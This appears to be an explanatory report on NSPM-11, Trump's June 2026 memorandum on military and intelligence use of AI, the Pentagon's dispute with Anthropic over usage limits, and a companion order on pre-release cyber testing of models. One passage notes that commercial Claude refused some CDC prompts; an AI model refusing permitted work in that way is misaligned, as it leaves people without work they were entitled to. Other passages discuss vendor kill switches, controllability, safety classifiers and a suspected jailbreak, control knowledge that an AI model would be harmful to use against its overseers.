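# NSPM-11: Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in the US military and intelligence agencies

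## What NSPM-11 is and how a presidential memorandum works

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) is an order from President Donald Trump on how the US armed forces and intelligence agencies should acquire and use artificial intelligence. Trump signed it on 5 June 2026 under the title "Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise". The published text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is addressed to fifteen federal officials, including the secretaries of state, defense, energy and homeland security, the attorney general, the directors of national intelligence, the CIA and the FBI, and the heads of the government's budget and personnel offices. Much of the text, however, is about companies. In the months before the signing, the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department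 of War) had quarreled openly with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to keep limits on military use of its model, Claude.

Under the main orders, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must adopt the most advanced AI models from several vendors, and they had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to change their purchasing procedures to speed this up. They must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. The defense secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. A policy for AI in the government's most sensitive computer systems, a plan for more computing capacity and a classified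 annex were due by the same date. Other orders cover protecting American AI companies' models from theft and copying, training staff, and a reserve of outside experts. Trump also rescinded NSM-25, President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on the same subject.

### Legal force

Presidents have issued national security directives since shortly after the Second World War, and nearly every administration has renamed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) lists National Security Presidential Directives under George W. Bush, Presidential Policy Directives under Barack Obama and National Security Presidential Memoranda under Trump. Many stay secret for years or decades, but NSPM-11 is public apart from its annex.

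The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that a presidential directive, whatever its label, has the same substantive effect as an executive order and survives a change of administration until a president acts on it. Biden's NSM-25, for example, remained in effect for more than sixteen months after his term ended, until Trump replaced it.

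*Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that a directive's authority must come from either the president's own constitutional powers or a power that Congress has delegated. In NSPM-11, Trump invokes the Constitution and the laws in general terms. For the order on ending contracts, he also cites the statute that divides responsibility for federal information security among agency heads. Section 7 preserves each agency's existing legal authority, so officials who carry out the memorandum are using powers their offices already had, in the way the president wants. If an agency is slow to comply, it is up to the president to press or dismiss its head.

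The president is not the superior of private companies, so the memorandum reaches them through contracts and existing law. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policy goals into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). To carry out the order to end contracts, an agency may terminate for default, when a contractor has failed to perform, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants the work. The order also covers companies that serve an agency only as subcontractors, and agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year. The security partnerships that Trump orders are for "willing" companies. An AI developer that sells nothing to these agencies, directly or through others, has no duties under NSPM-11.

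Every order in the memorandum is subject to the availability of appropriations, and the text repeats this condition for the planned computing facilities and AI test range. Congress can refuse the funds. It can also change a statute that a directive rests on, or write the president's policy into law so that no successor can drop it alone.

Section 7 also says that the memorandum creates no right that a private party could enforce in court. This wording is standard; the same sentence closes a Biden cybersecurity order reprinted in the U.S. Code under *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. A citizen who suspects an agency of unlawful surveillance with AI therefore cannot sue for breach of NSPM-11, and a vendor cannot sue because the Pentagon was slow to adopt its model. Both would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute. As Richards notes, the general law on agency decisions does not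 let courts review the president's own acts, but courts can strike down what agencies do to carry them out. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down agencies' actions to cut off Anthropic on Trump's instructions, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### The national security enterprise and its computer systems

The memorandum calls the bodies that must follow it the "national security enterprise". The term covers the Pentagon, the Intelligence Community, and any other agencies that develop, deploy or use national security systems "or otherwise serve a ...". The last phrase has no clear limit. *Members of the IC*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists eighteen organizations in the Intelligence Community. That office and the CIA are independent. Nine others belong to the Pentagon, including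 the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects government networks. The remaining seven are part of civilian departments, such as the FBI in the Justice Department and an intelligence office in the Treasury.

Under the U.S. Code, a computer or communications system is a national security system if it meets any one of several tests. It qualifies if it involves intelligence work, code-making and code-breaking related to national security, command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is critical to directly fulfilling a military or intelligence mission, though this test excludes routine administrative systems such as payroll and personnel. Any system that holds information the government must keep classified qualifies too, even a payroll system.

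The distinction matters because national security systems have separate rules. A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed a companion order on their cybersecurity, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). It re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems, whose four members come from the Pentagon, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office and the NSA. Agencies that own such systems, including civilian agencies, must comply with the committee's directives. Under NSPM-11, the committee and the budget director were to write the policy for AI in these systems and keep it as close as appropriate to the rules for ordinary federal systems.

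### How an agency comes to run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. To train one, a company runs a program through an enormous amount of text and other data while an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the data well. Further training shapes how the model answers, including which requests it refuses. The finished weights are a very large file. Running the model requires that file and enough computing hardware, so users who lack either must send their requests to someone who has both.

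The vendor's control over a model therefore depends on where the weights are stored. If the vendor hosts the model on its own servers, it can filter requests, swap in a different version or end access. If a cloud company hosts it, the vendor hands over the model and the cloud company runs the machines. An agency can also keep the weights on its own hardware, which leaves the vendor with the least control. For classified work, the Pentagon uses separate network environments. Federal News Network, in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), describes Impact Level 6 as the environment for information up to the secret level and Impact Level 7 as the one for highly restricted data. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would deploy AI on both.

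The fullest public account of such an arrangement concerns Claude, because the Northern District of California had to establish the facts. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of other models and people, before anyone approves it for operations. Once deployed, the model does not change. On evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot send a patch, as a maker of ordinary software would. An update requires training a new model that replaces the old one entirely, and the testing starts again.

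The safeguards also depend on the version of Claude. Anthropic's commercial product includes safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which the company cannot read. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix.

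The usage terms come last. In them, the customer agrees by contract not to do certain things. The terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

Several parties share control of a deployed model, so two parties can disagree about who controls it. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test each model beforehand, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Government lawyers replied in the California case that the company could still secretly change a model's behavior before delivery. The two claims are compatible because one concerns the model already in place and the other concerns its successor. An agency that distrusts the successor can decline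 it, but it then keeps an aging model while others get newer ones. Other vendors' arrangements may differ from Anthropic's, and a vendor that hosts its own model would have far more control over it.

### Four pillars and four definitions

Trump's policy in the memorandum has four "pillars". Adoption means finding missions where AI would help, removing unnecessary barriers, and giving national security staff broad access to frontier models "without delay". Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source AI from large and small suppliers to those missions. Agencies may build or customize their own systems where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, and should share them across the enterprise where possible.

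Assurance is the most technical pillar. It bars vendors from disabling or changing a deployed system, and it requires testing. All AI the agencies adopt must also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design. Section 6 defines these four terms.

- Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The model translates clear recordings in the languages it was built for, day after day, without crashing or dropping messages.
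- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. The translations remain usable when the recording is full of static or the speaker has an unfamiliar dialect.
- Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" toward given objectives. The agency can get the model to give priority to talk of missile movements and to leave out private family conversations.
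- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. A supervisor notices that the model has begun to confuse two place names, and can withdraw it or restore an earlier version.

These definitions set no thresholds. How much static the translator must withstand depends on the testing methods that the Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit by 3 October 2026. Controllability requires that somebody can watch and intervene, but not that a person approve each action beforehand. The definition of steerability refers only to "a given set of objectives", with no mention of who sets them, and the vendor does much of the shaping during training. Nguyen and Horowitz, two former national security officials, assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*,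 and Nguyen takes steerability to mean steerable to the commander's intent.

Under the accountability pillar, agencies may not develop or use AI for censorship, for building in an ideological slant, or for surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the signing describes the surveillance ban as covering only unlawful surveillance of the American people, but the memorandum itself has no such limit. Even the memorandum's broader wording bans only surveillance that lacks authority or breaks the law, so it adds little to existing limits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, dismissed the civil liberties language as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars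 Journal, considered the commitments unusually clear but found no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty to enforce them. The criticism about enforcement is largely fair. An agency head who grants an exception to keep a disfavored vendor must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the accountability pillar has no comparable duty. The policy for AI in national security systems could add one, since it was to include reporting requirements.

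### Chronology

The Northern District of California recounts the course of the Anthropic dispute in its August 2026 order.

- **October 2024:** President Biden issues NSM-25, his national security memorandum on AI.
- **July 2025:** The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- **9 January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use".
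- **27 February 2026:** Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces that the Pentagon will designate the company a supply chain risk, a finding meant for suppliers that endanger security.
- **26 March 2026:** The California court blocks these measures while the case proceeds.
- **1 May 2026:** The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks.
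- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity.
- **5 June 2026:** Trump signs NSPM-11 and rescinds NSM-25.
- **27 August 2026:** The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- **3 September and 3 October 2026:** The memorandum's 90-day and 120-day deadlines expire.
- **20 November 2026:** Trump orders federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, Crowell & Moring report.

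## July 2025 to June 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. From the start, Anthropic's terms excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and for more than a year the Pentagon raised no security objection to them. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, was meant to spread AI use across the department.

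The dispute grew out of talks in the fall of 2025 about expanding the use of Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform through which the Pentagon wants to give AI models to its three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about the restrictions by email and exchanged draft contract language.

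### The two exceptions

Anthropic's argument about surveillance starts from a gap in the law that Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a capable model can combine many of them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do this for very large numbers of people. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

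Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability. Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, might one day prove critical to national defense. But he thought current models made too many mistakes to be used in them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Better technology could therefore remove this objection, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

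Pentagon officials objected to a private company making the decision at all. They believed that the law sets the limits on the armed forces and that a supplier's terms of service should not add to them. This position is easy to defend where the law is clear, but the law leaves a great deal open on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, argued in a July 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. She wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. If she is right, much of what Anthropic wanted to exclude is lawful, and the main restraint on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which a defense secretary can rewrite.

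### Hegseth's January strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand on Anthropic a rule for every vendor. That day the Department of War (2026) sent its senior leaders an AI strategy, a six-page order to make the armed forces "AI-first". It sets up seven projects, including AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making a model follow human intentions.

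Near the end of the document, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department's head of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's two exceptions were usage policy constraints of this kind, and Hegseth made no provision for keeping them.

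By then, both sides were airing their views in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and in February he gave an interview to the *New York Times*. Hegseth told an audience that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### From the meeting to the ban, 24 to 27 February

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February to agree to all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and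 cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, treat Claude as essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wished. He also called the two threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger and the other its product as indispensable. They are less contradictory than he claimed, because a military can need a product and distrust its maker. But a supply chain risk designation is meant for cases where sabotage is feared, and by Heck's account Hegseth said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe or vulnerable to tampering.

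At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order that every federal agency "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and also forbade any company that does business with the military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred an aircraft maker from using Claude in its payroll office. Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that the law let Hegseth restrict only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts, and that the government had never before publicly applied such a designation to an American company.

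Civilian agencies complied within days. The federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal issued stop-work orders.

### The designation of 3 March

The formal documents followed the announcement. Michael's four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's reasons is dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, from title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets him keep a supplier out of national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March, the same day it sued in California, Anthropic petitioned a federal appeals court in Washington over the use of the 2018 law (Anthropic, 2026).

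Michael's memo is the fullest statement of the Pentagon's case from the time. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, or let it degrade by feeding it new data. He argued that the contract negotiation had turned into a security threat because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", used the talks for publicity, and grown hostile in the press. He also said that during active operations, its leaders had questioned how the military was using Claude.

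The technical argument was weak, because Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov once it was deployed, and Michael described no way for it to gain access. His first charge about the negotiations is true and undisputed. Whether Anthropic sought an approval role depends on how one describes a single offer. Michael later testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a role in operational decisions and said its exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Both accounts may be accurate, because Anthropic was offering to loosen a ban, but an officer who has to call a company before acting would reasonably describe that as asking for approval.

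In California, the complaint about publicity did the most damage to the government's case, as the court treated it in August as evidence of unlawful retaliation. The appeals court in Washington saw no retaliation and upheld the designation under the other law in September, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Negotiations were still under way when Hegseth signed. On the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". The same day, the press published an internal message in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon contract "safety theater" and said the government disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. On 5 March Amodei apologized for the message's tone, explaining that he had written it within hours of the ban, but the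 two sides did not reach an agreement.

Also on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days, by 1 September, and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. The Pentagon canceled its own contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 3 June, two days before Trump signed NSPM-11, the Pentagon refused to reconsider the designation.

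### What Anthropic asked about Venezuela and Iran

Michael's last charge, that Anthropic questioned a military use of Claude, is the hardest to check, because accounts differ on who questioned what. In his memo, he wrote that Anthropic's "leadership" had questioned a use that the existing contract clearly permitted. In a court declaration of 17 March, he traced this to a comment that one unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* gives a broader account, in which Anthropic in February questioned the reported use of Claude to plan combat operations against Venezuela, where US forces had carried out an operation in January, and against Iran.

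Amodei says Anthropic "never raised objections to particular military operations". The government does not dispute that he told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question. The Northern District of California's order does not name the operation, and the court could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the task, or the task's legality or morality. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. The evidence therefore supports the claim that somebody at Anthropic asked a question, but falls well short of showing that the company tried to interfere.

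### Other vendors' terms

While breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed deals with the company's rivals. It reached one with Elon Musk's xAI for classified systems on about 23 February, and one with OpenAI on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. But OpenAI also listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two are close to Anthropic's exceptions.

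OpenAI planned to enforce its limits by technical means. It would serve its models only from the cloud, not on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as drones). It would also run and update its own safety software, including classifiers that flag forbidden requests. OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused but kept more practical control over its models than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov.

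The Decoder wrote that everyone was trying to answer why the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI but punished Anthropic for them. The published wording suggests a partial explanation. OpenAI's contract ties permitted use to the law and to protocols, so the government has a strong claim to judge what is allowed. Anthropic's exceptions would have applied even to conduct that everyone agreed was legal. By 27 February, Hegseth and Trump had also made the quarrel with Anthropic a public test of who commands the military, which left them little room to settle on similar terms.

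Google's terms are known only from a press report on the contract, which Reuters described in a story carried by the Jerusalem Post but could not verify. According to that report, the parties agree that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. If the report is accurate, the limits express a shared intent, but Google cannot enforce them against a use the government considers lawful. Google, quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, said it remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for these purposes without human oversight.

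On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with these suppliers. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and a startup called Reflection develop models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the chipmaker Nvidia are better known for the computing that models run on. Some companies were already on contract while others were still working out details, a Pentagon spokesperson told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Oracle joined hours after the first announcement. The Pentagon gave no starting dates or prices. Warren noted that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model.

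The War Department's only disclosure about limits was that the companies would deploy their AI for "lawful operational use". Oracle (2026) used almost the same phrase in its own release. Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts by 20 July. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's February language still applied, and whether the Pentagon had offered other companies narrower wording that it denied Anthropic. OpenAI kept stated limits in February, and Google probably has weaker ones. There is no public evidence that the other six companies have any limits beyond the law.

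### How far NSPM-11 answers the dispute

Trump names no company in the memorandum, but most specialists read it as a reply to Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that it was. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official under Biden, said the passages on working with companies clearly reflect the dispute. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, thought the memorandum was less about Anthropic's lawsuits than about "dependency on single suppliers", a continuing problem for the government. Shanahan thought that if the administration lost in court, it could use the memorandum as a new basis for canceling Anthropic's contracts. Tillipman considered this legally unlikely to work and thought the administration was preparing for its next dispute, with any vendor.

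Their disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Tillipman also believes the drafters studied what went wrong with Anthropic. Several phrases in the memorandum closely match events of the preceding months.

| Wording in NSPM-11 | Earlier events |
|---|---|
| "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" | On 1 May Michael called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" |
| A supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict" | Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war |
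| No company may be able to "disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system | The same memo raised each of these fears about Claude |
| The order to end contracts includes companies that work "as subcontractors" | The Pentagon used Claude Gov through partners' platforms; State Department staff were told to "strip them out as a sub" |
| Exceptions for "operational imperatives" | The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban |
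| "safeguarding the constitutional chain of command" | Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations |

Similar wording can mislead, because officials who deal with the same subject tend to use the same words. Hegseth's January strategy offers a better test, since he issued it before the open break with Anthropic. Much of NSPM-11 already appears in that strategy, so the dispute isn't needed to explain those parts. The order on recruiting technical staff, with its "special hiring and pay authorities" and "novel talent programs", repeats the strategy almost word for word. The strategy also rejects ideological bias in models, calls for removing barriers to adoption and demands the newest models soon after release. It supports the use of several suppliers too, since Hegseth called for competition and for systems whose parts the Pentagon could replace quickly.

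The memorandum bars vendors from disabling or changing a deployed system, orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly defy the policy, and creates a system of temporary exceptions. The January text has no counterpart to any of these provisions. All three deal with uncooperative vendors, and the Pentagon had fought with one, Anthropic, between the two documents. This is stronger evidence for Shanahan's reading than any single phrase. Nguyen makes a similar point in a joint assessment with Horowitz, writing that the demand for control of deployed systems "cannot be read apart from the standoff".

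The facts also support Tillipman's point about single suppliers. Before the 2026 deals, Claude was the only AI tool allowed in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, so a break with Anthropic threatened to leave the military without a model on its most important networks. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), officials blame this dependence on Biden's NSM-25. That explanation is incomplete at best. The Pentagon first used Claude under Biden, but it deepened its dependence under Trump in 2025, with Claude Gov and the July agreement.

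The memorandum matches the Pentagon's account of the dispute more closely than it matches the facts. Its most distinctive demand is that no vendor have the "capability" to block or alter a fielded system, which Anthropic did not have over Claude Gov. Anthropic's contract did contain two exceptions, but the memorandum addresses those only indirectly and never uses the words "any lawful use". To reject a vendor's usage limits under NSPM-11, an official must argue that a contract term amounts to a capability to "prevent use of" a system. The alternative is to rely on Hegseth's January instruction, which binds only the Pentagon.

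## 2 to 5 June 2026: the executive order and the memorandum

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, three days before he signed NSPM-11. Unlike the memorandum, the order is about what anyone might do with a very capable model, especially breaking into computer systems.

Until then, the administration had mostly tried to speed up AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster innovation, more AI infrastructure and American leadership in AI diplomacy. In March 2026 Trump published a legislative framework on subjects such as child protection, free speech and workforce training. Unlike the two June documents, the framework needs Congress to pass laws. In July 2025 Trump also ordered the federal government not to use ideologically biased models, and the memorandum repeats this for the national security agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes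 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, also lists a December 2025 order against varying state AI laws and a national cyber strategy from March 2026.

The push for the June order began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities, according to a critical analysis by the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change of approach. Trump was expected to sign an order that month but backed away over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary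 cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order he eventually signed asks companies for at most 30 days of early access to their models, while an earlier draft had asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

### The order's cybersecurity tasks

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives agencies 30 or 60 days for most tasks, so the deadlines were 2 July and 1 August 2026. By 2 July the Committee on National Security Systems had to prioritize the cyber defense of national security systems, and the defense secretary had to do the same for the Pentagon's own systems. Trump did not specify how, asking only for "appropriate and expeditious action".

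The instructions for civilian systems are more specific. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had until 2 July to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. It also had to help states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Trump named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of these operators.

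By the same date the Treasury had to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the White House's national cyber director. When several organizations scan the same software with AI, they may duplicate one another's work or report more flaws than its maintainers can fix. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. AI companies and infrastructure operators may take part voluntarily. The budget office also had to look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws, and the personnel office had until 1 August to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The attorney general, who has no deadline, must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

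Trump provided no new money for any of this. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July.

### Reviewing models before release

Section 3 of the order sets up a review of new models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with White House offices and the Commerce Department, had until 1 August to develop classified benchmarks for testing a model's cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA.

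A company can ask for this decision while it is still developing a model. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and limit how officials use the model. The company and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model before its general release so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

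The 30 days in the order come before the release to the other trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. The public could therefore wait longer. Trump set no limit on that further wait and did not say what should happen if the tests reveal something alarming.

Companies can decline to take part. Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Companies that join may get closer help with security but may face more probing questions about how they built their models. The information they hand over could make the government's systems a more attractive target for hackers.

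The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment, though the Commerce Department's May agreements make it doubtful that it was the first. The order did add a central role for an intelligence agency, the NSA.

### What followed from the order

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took both models off the market. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, links the decision to a disagreement over a suspected "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group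 of partners, at the government's request. The general release came on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

The Center for American Progress calls these events "de facto licensing", arguing that a company that has seen a competitor's products disappear will not treat a government request as optional. The administration has a legal answer, because Section 3 only prevents that section itself from being used to authorize a license and leaves export controls alone. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it makes a good case that companies do not treat these requests as optional in practice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as "bad news", so the company evidently gave up a wider launch it wanted.

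A White House official told Semafor that the voluntary framework the order called for was ready on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 4 August, officials presented it to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders do not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are, so a developer that was not invited cannot easily tell whether the framework applies to its next model. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

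There is an obvious justification for keeping the benchmarks secret, since a published test of hacking ability could help hackers. Withholding the list of participants and the scheme's legal basis is harder to justify. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain both, along with the framework itself, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the national cyber director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

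The framework is the main thing agencies have built on Executive Order 14409. On 29 September the White House added another executive order and an accord with AI companies, which the vice president presented as cooperation instead of regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

### NSPM-11 section by section

The memorandum has seven sections. Section 1 explains its purpose, section 2 contains the four pillars, sections 3 to 5 assign the work, section 6 defines terms and section 7 contains the standard legal provisions. Counted from 5 June, the 90-day period ended on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day period on 3 October.

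| Section | Who is responsible | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
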